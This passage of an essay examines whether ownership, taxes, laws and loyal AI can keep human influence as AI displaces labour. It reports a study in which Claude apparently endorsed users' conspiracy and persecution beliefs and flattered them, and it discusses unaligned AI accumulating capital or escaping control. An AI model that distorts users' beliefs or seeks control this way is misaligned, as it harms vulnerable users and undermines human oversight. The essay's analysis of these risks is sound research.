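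His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines two hostile camps forming, one of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology and one of people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. The workers at risk this time are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than farm labourers did.

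He uses *social singularity* to mean the point at which the expectation of advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI itself. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, a widespread belief that machines are about to take over could produce the laws and protests that stop them. The local campaigns that led to the cancellation of American data centres in early 2026 are a small step in that direction.

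This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society declines smoothly and nobody objects. But revolts can fail, as when the Luddites did not stop the factories. Jedlička concedes that suppressing an uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before an uprising interrupts it. He doesn't predict which will happen.

The timing of resistance may matter more than its strength. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed scripts. If the writers had walked out after software could write everything the studios wanted, the studios could have waited indefinitely. So people can resist most effectively by refusing to work while machines still can't do the work without them, which is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss. Later, they would have to rely on votes, property or force.

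### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* provides some direct evidence of how AI affects its users. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a tool that groups and summarises conversations without showing researchers the raw text. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and two also helped write the gradual disempowerment paper.

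The study calls people *situationally disempowered* if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In its example, a developer wants to clear a forest, and a resident asks an AI system for help with a public comment. The system might tell her the forest is scrubland, persuade her that jobs matter more than wildlife, or write a comment that misstates her view.

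The researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. The most common severe form was the potential for distorted beliefs, which they found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable. Conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health had the highest rates. But even a low rate affects a lot of people. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week and one in 10,000 went badly wrong, that would be 80,000 a week.

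In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or called a partner "toxic". Some users asked Claude to write every message in a romance, and it supplied the wording, the emojis and advice such as waiting three or four hours before replying. In a few cases there was evidence of actual harm, where people acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, or regretted sending messages it had drafted, including one person who wrote, "it wasn't me".

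Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. In the researchers' tests, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer sometimes ranked the more disempowering answer higher. The share of rated conversations with this potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

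Of the findings, the approval ratings bear most directly on the society-wide argument. They support its fourth step, because a company that trains its models on what users like could unintentionally make them more disempowering, much as competition for an audience produced more falsehoods in El and Zou's experiment. The ratings don't show that this has happened. People who enjoy deferring to a machine may also have good reasons for doing so.

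The study also suggests that people who work with AI may outcompete those who don't, even if what they produce reflects their own values less well. Important work could then gradually reflect less of what people want, even while people are still doing it. For now, severe problems are rare and concentrated in personal matters rather than technical work, so this change would have to come from milder effects or from AI systems that influence people more than those studied.

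The study also measures something different from the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It doesn't count a lost skill as disempowerment if people can still act on their values without it, as when satellite navigation replaces steering by the stars. By that standard, Oberman's driver, who can no longer find the way home alone, isn't disempowered as long as the directions are right. The society-wide argument is largely about what people could do if the directions became wrong. Governments and companies could stop needing people even if every chatbot conversation were accurate and respectful.

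## Whether ownership, law and loyal machines can preserve human influence

If governments and companies stopped needing people's work, people might keep their influence by owning the machines or by making the laws that govern them. They might also rely on machines that are loyal to them and capable enough to match any rival's. Defenders of each idea often take the other two for granted.

### Living on property

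People don't have to be useful to own things. A retired engineer can live on dividends for thirty years, and an infant can inherit an estate. In Restrepo's model almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, so people could live very well without working if they owned it. They could also influence what the economy produces by choosing what to buy and by voting their shares. The pump company's owners could still have it make irrigation pumps even if no human had designed or sold a pump for decades.

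Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* quotes a description of the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". In this scenario, everyone lives well, but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* objects that a static society with a locked-in ruling caste would end human ambition.

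Retired people and heirs keep their wealth without working, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that ownership can preserve human influence. Nobody has seen a society in which everyone is retired. Today's retirees and heirs live among people who still work, including the human judges and police who protect their savings, and most of those officials hope to retire one day too.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that owners could lose control even if everyone kept obeying the law. He compares them to Europe's landowning aristocrats, who held most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began. Within a century or two, the aristocrats had lost most of their influence, in many countries without violence.

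One reason is that the valuable form of capital shifted from land to factories and railways. Aristocrats could have sold their land and bought a little of everything, but most of the growth came from new firms, many of which grew from a small loan and never needed an aristocrat's money. Investors today face the same problem because index funds buy shares in established companies and miss most startups.

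Landowners also didn't know what to charge. Suppose a field earns a surplus of £100 a year under wheat and £1,000 as the site of a cotton mill. The landowner knows nothing about cotton, so he asks the mill owner for only £150. The mill owner keeps the other £850 and builds a second mill. Millidge expects AI systems that trade on their own account to build up wealth in the same way, because they will understand the new economy better than human investors do.

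Even small losses of ownership compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks new entrants capture far more than 1%. If the owners lost half their share each round, they would have less than 1% of their original share after seven rounds, and faster growth would shorten the time between rounds.

Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the website LessWrong disagreed about whether old elites kept their wealth. One said that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Either way, a lord's great-grandson may live comfortably but have no influence over how his country is run, which is what relative disempowerment means. Millidge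 himself expects most people to get much richer in absolute terms.

A more important problem with the comparison is that the mill owners who overtook the aristocrats were people, so humans as a group lost nothing. Machines today cannot legally own anything. Current owners may well lose out to newcomers, as Millidge says, but humanity loses its share only if machines accumulate property for themselves or manage property that no living person can redirect.

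### How a 90% share becomes 10%

Property that nobody can redirect could grow very fast. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, and the other 10% belongs to funds that reinvest everything they earn. Both earn 20% a year. People spend half of their return, so their capital grows by 10% a year, while the funds grow by 20%. After *t* years people's share is

*share* = 0.9 × 1.1^*t* / (0.9 × 1.1^*t* + 0.1 × 1.2^*t*)

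It falls to about half after 25 years and to about 10% after 50. By then people are 117 times as rich as at the start, so they may not feel that anything has gone wrong.

The consequences depend on who owns and controls the funds. If they belong to a few patient families, people still own everything, but most people own very little. If they are trusts with fixed instructions and AI managers, nobody alive can change how most of the world's capital is used.

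In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mainly expect wealth to concentrate in patient families. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. If machines can also do the work, more capital no longer needs more workers, and this limit on inequality disappears.

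People would enter such an economy from very unequal positions. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Poorer families that own something mostly own a home, which is badly suited to an automated economy. Much of the value of a city home comes from being near other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. They calculate that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, where someone could put solar panels.

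The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The highest figure recorded for a country's income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push income inequality to around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Inequality would keep rising if the rich saved more or had better investments, as they do now. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

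In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht objects that capital can push labour's share towards zero only if its return, after wear and obsolescence, stays high enough for ever. Scarce land could lower that return, and so could rapid progress, since next year's AI makes this year's less valuable. In the example, if the return were 4% instead of 20% and people still spent half of it, they would hold about 77% of capital after 50 years. But obsolescence also reduces the wealth of owners who do nothing. If AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, as one study found, $100,000 worth of them would be worth about $17,000 after five years, whereas an aristocrat's land did not become obsolete.

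To keep their influence, owners also have to control what they own. Millidge notes that shareholders already know much less than managers and can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would know still more and act faster, so people could lose control of their companies long before their share of the capital fell.

### Taxing the machines and sharing the proceeds

People who own nothing need the state to give them a claim on the machines' output. The payments could be generous. If a country of 10 million people produced $10 trillion a year, a tax of 10% would pay each of them a basic income of $100,000. The hard part would be collecting the tax and keeping the payments going.

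Trammell and Patel think redistribution would get easier in some ways. Governments today tax cautiously, partly to avoid discouraging work and enterprise, but machines don't need to be rewarded for effort. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Trammell and Patel recommend high taxes on large fortunes, especially large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they had saved to spend if they lived longer, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do.

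Capital is difficult to tax because it can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all his new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, he would take around a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100%, he would take less than a year. Robot factories also don't need a trained local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, including international waters. Other countries can put pressure on a small tax haven today, but a haven that attracted most of the world's machines might outgrow them all.

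Land can't be moved, so governments could tax it without either problem. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and a tax on them can't raise more than that. Trammell and Patel therefore think an effective tax on capital needs a worldwide agreement, and they are not very hopeful about getting one.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI instead of its ownership. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. A token tax adds a percentage to that charge. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company owes the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so Argentina would get revenue when its residents pay to use a model running in Texas.

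The proposal exempts tokens that businesses use to make other things, to avoid discouraging investment. The pump company would therefore pay no tax on the system that replaced Ana, the purchasing officer. The tax could help fund her basic income but would not protect her job. However, Irwin and colleagues also support taxing machines to remove the incentive to replace people.

Collecting the tax would be difficult too. Only the AI company can see exactly how many tokens a model used, including those used for hidden reasoning. Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computing power to check the count from outside. If that fails, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model. Auditors would examine the model itself only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods don't work yet. A company that runs a freely available model on its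 own computers would escape all three unless governments kept track of the chips.

Powerful countries may also object. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its internet companies, and it could do the same to countries that tax tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws.

Public ownership would avoid the need to tax private owners. The state could own all the data centres and let AI entrepreneurs compete to run businesses in them, while citizens received cash and voted. Trammell and Patel discuss this arrangement and point out that it needn't involve central planning. But every citizen would then depend on payments that the government could threaten to stop. Trammell and Patel argue for giving people capital instead, so that the government would have to confiscate it to cut off their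 income. Confiscation is harder to hide than a missed payment and easier to challenge in court, if a court will hear the case.

### Rules that keep people in charge

Laws can also limit what machines may do. Millidge would ban AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people, and would require that humans can audit and control the rest. He thinks businesses have little reason to build such independent systems, because obedient ones are more useful to them. A reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue a long-term goal is worth more than one who can't, and that the same is probably true of software.

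A ban on machines owning property would not by itself preserve human influence. The purchasing system at the pump company owns nothing, but it decides how the company spends its money. A machine can likewise control a foundation's money even if all the trustees are human. The law would have to ensure that some living person could actually redirect each large pool of capital, and signatures alone wouldn't prove that.

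Trammell and Patel mention a simpler rule, a minimum rate of spending. American foundations already have to spend about 5% of their assets each year, but a fund that earns 20% would still grow at about 15%. If the funds in the example had to spend 10% of their assets a year, they would grow at 10% like everyone else's capital, and people's share would stay at 90%.

Some people would object to such limits on moral grounds. One of Millidge's readers argues that if capable AI systems deserve to be treated as people, a peaceful transfer of control to them might be no worse than leaving the world to our children. Another replies by asking whether he can have all the first reader's possessions. The first reader's argument is about whether human purposes ought to prevail and gives no reason to think they would.

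Many proposals also require a person to make important decisions. If that person doesn't improve the decisions, they will look like a waste of time and money, and every budget review will be a chance to remove them. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to decide for themselves in this way. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to worsen *policy myopia*, the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden problems.

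A hypothetical ministry has 20 analysts who study risks decades away. Every year a scandal fills the news, and the minister permanently moves a tenth of those remaining to deal with it. After seven years fewer than ten are left, though nobody decided to close the unit. As the experts leave, the minister relies more on AI advice, which gives him even less reason to replace them. Eventually the advice reflects whatever goals people gave the AI systems years earlier, and nobody in the ministry knows enough to change them.

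Sahoo simulated this process and found that ordinary safeguards delay it but don't prevent it. In the simulation, governments lose the capacity to recover in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with formal ways to challenge decisions and guaranteed attention for serious problems. The model describes a world nobody has observed, so these figures are no guide to actual dates. Sahoo also argues, more usefully, that a right to challenge a decision is worthless without people who understand the decision well enough to challenge it.

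He therefore wants constitutions to protect the budgets of long-term institutions and to reserve some decisions for human deliberation, even when it is slower and worse. People would deliberate partly to keep the ability to do it, much as pilots practise landing by hand. This is a better reason for keeping people involved than the hope that they will catch the machine's mistakes. But a country would have to keep accepting some slower and worse decisions while its rivals left theirs to machines.

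### Who would enforce the law

A state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to obey any of these laws protecting them. Irwin and colleagues propose passing such laws now, before governments lose the incentive. But they want the tax to begin only after AI has produced dramatic growth or profits. A government would then start paying when it no longer needed its people and was most tempted to repeal the law.

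Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if people's work were no longer needed. They argue that people can have power because others need them or because they could do great damage, and that many people may keep the power to do damage after others stop needing them. They compare the balance of power to fitness, which used to come from physical work and now comes from going to the gym. Similarly, a society that no longer got a balance of power from work would have to arrange one deliberately.

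In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, a researcher who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" calls this argument unconvincing. The engineered diseases that Trammell and Patel mention would kill people but leave data centres running. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people or to control them more tightly. The threat would also give the most influence to whoever is most willing to release a virus, whereas voting gives everyone the same say, however patient or reckless they are.

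Acting early could still help by giving people shares that are hard to take back later. Repealing a tax takes one vote, but taking back shares that millions of people have held for twenty years is harder, especially if judges, soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate. Once machines do those jobs, that protection depends on whom the machines obey. If a president orders an automated police force to seize everyone's shares, and its designers built it to follow the president, the early law fails. The law can still protect the shares, even when the state no longer needs people to do these jobs, if the force was built to follow the constitution and check with the courts, and really does so.

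### Loyal machines and the strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) asks what loyal machines could achieve against disloyal ones. The assumption is that for "any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future", a group of people of similar size can use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

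Suppose people hold 99% of the world's resources, and an AI that pursues goals nobody wants holds 1%. The people could form 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If the AI makes money by building chip factories, each group's own AI can build them too and put the money in the group's account. No group does worse than the AI, so people together should end up with about 99% of the influence. This argument, from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, works only if every group can copy the AI's strategy.

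Copying could also have protected the owners whose share fell to 10%. At the start they own 90 of the 100 units of capital, earn 18 a year and spend 9. Suppose they put 45 units into a fund that reinvests everything and live on the other 45, which earn 9 a year. Their fund grows exactly as fast as the rival funds, and after 50 years they still hold about 82% of all capital instead of 10%. But their spending stays at 9 a year, when it would otherwise have grown more than a hundredfold.

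Christiano says the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough to act on while looking for the ways it fails. He lists eleven.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How much it worries Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | People can build clever machines but not loyal ones | The most important |
| Later generations | Future people want different things | Little, unless technology changes people drastically |
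| Institutions | Companies or bureaucracies pursue goals of their own | Less than AI alignment |
| Fragile bodies | A rival threatens a plague or ruins the ecosystems people need | A real liability, though extreme defences exist |
| Fragile minds | A rival manipulates the people whom loyal machines obey | Possibly worse, since people won't want to isolate themselves |
| Uneven persuasion | Simple ideas win more converts than subtle ones | More urgent, because it needs no powerful AI |
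| Threats | A small group threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half | Could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Some groups don't care if the world is destroyed | Probably small |
| Coordination | Machines with clearly stated goals combine more easily than people | Probably manageable |
| Simulations | Influence over simulated civilisations changes the best strategy | Unclear, and probably minor |
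| Other wants | People spend resources on living well | Mostly a loss that happens once |

A machine that is loyal to a person can be attacked through that person. If a machine's goal is to do what Ana wants, a rival can kill her or persuade her to want something else. A machine built only to make paperclips doesn't have this weakness, because its goal is in its own code. Ana's machine could protect her by keeping her in a sealed room and screening her messages, but she would then lose most of what she wanted it to protect.

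Human wants are also hard to state. A machine built to make paperclips and another built to make staples can agree on a fixed ratio and merge their factories. Two groups of people who don't yet know what they want have no such clear goals to bargain over, so they may have to agree first on how they will decide. Christiano suggests they could hold a lottery for control of the combined resources, with each group's chance of winning proportional to its contribution. Each group's expected share would stay the same, but most people would be unhappy to lose everything.

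Recklessness may matter more than Christiano thinks. Suppose a dangerous experiment doubles the resources of whoever tries it, but has a 10% chance of destroying everyone. Cautious people hold 99 units and refuse. A group with 1 unit doesn't care about the danger and tries it seven times. Everyone has a 48% chance of surviving, and if they do, the group has 128 units, more than half the total. Loyal machines could copy the experiment only by taking the same risk. Christiano expects few such cases, because causing extinction by accident seems harder than causing it on purpose, but he says this could change with technology.

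Christiano's fellow researcher Wei Dai raises the deeper objection that a machine deferring to its owner's wishes will also defer to the owner's mistakes, while a rival won't be limited by them. If the best strategy is too subtle for Ana to understand, her machine must either not use it or act without her real approval. Christiano replies that Ana could give a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep her in control of it, and that the machine should do what she would want on reflection. Dai suspects him of interpreting her wishes narrowly to argue that the machine is safe and broadly to argue that it can compete, and they didn't settle the disagreement.

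Other readers of Christiano's post were doubtful too. On its page, 23 people gave a probability that the assumption is close enough to act on, and the median was 28%. They chose to answer, so this is not a proper survey. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, agrees that people who hold 99% of the resources and have loyal machines would probably keep those resources, provided they don't fight each other. He doubts that people would start in that position, because if they fail to make machines loyal, the disloyal ones may have most of the resources from the beginning.

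### How the three depend on one another

Ownership relies on both law and loyal machines. Shares have value only if courts recognise them, and they give control only if managers obey. One of Millidge's LessWrong readers argues that if people can build aligned machines as competitive as unaligned ones, they will avoid the aristocrats' problem, as the aristocrats would have if a fixed fraction of the industrialists had worked faithfully for them. Another asks why powerful machines that disliked human property rights would go on recognising them. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi similarly complains that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume the world will go on supporting people.

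Once machines enforce the law, law depends on their loyalty. It also depends on how widely ownership is spread, because a government that gets all its revenue from three companies will struggle to regulate them. Yet loyal machines can't replace law, because strategy stealing, in which people use their AIs to copy whatever strategies work for others, preserves the shares people start with. A loyal AI helps someone who owns 1% of the world's capital keep that 1%, but it does nothing for someone who owns no capital and can't pay for the computers needed to run it. Christiano points out that a majority with loyal machines can stop a dangerous minority instead of just copying it, but this requires an agreement about who may stop whom.

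Once people no longer do the managing and policing, ownership and law can preserve human influence only if the machines doing that work are loyal. Even with loyal machines, a country has to decide whose wishes count through law and the distribution of property, which is easiest while the people who would lose most still have work that others need. Nobody yet knows how to check that a machine will stay loyal for fifty years, so a country that acted early would be relying on machines its engineers had not yet learned to build.
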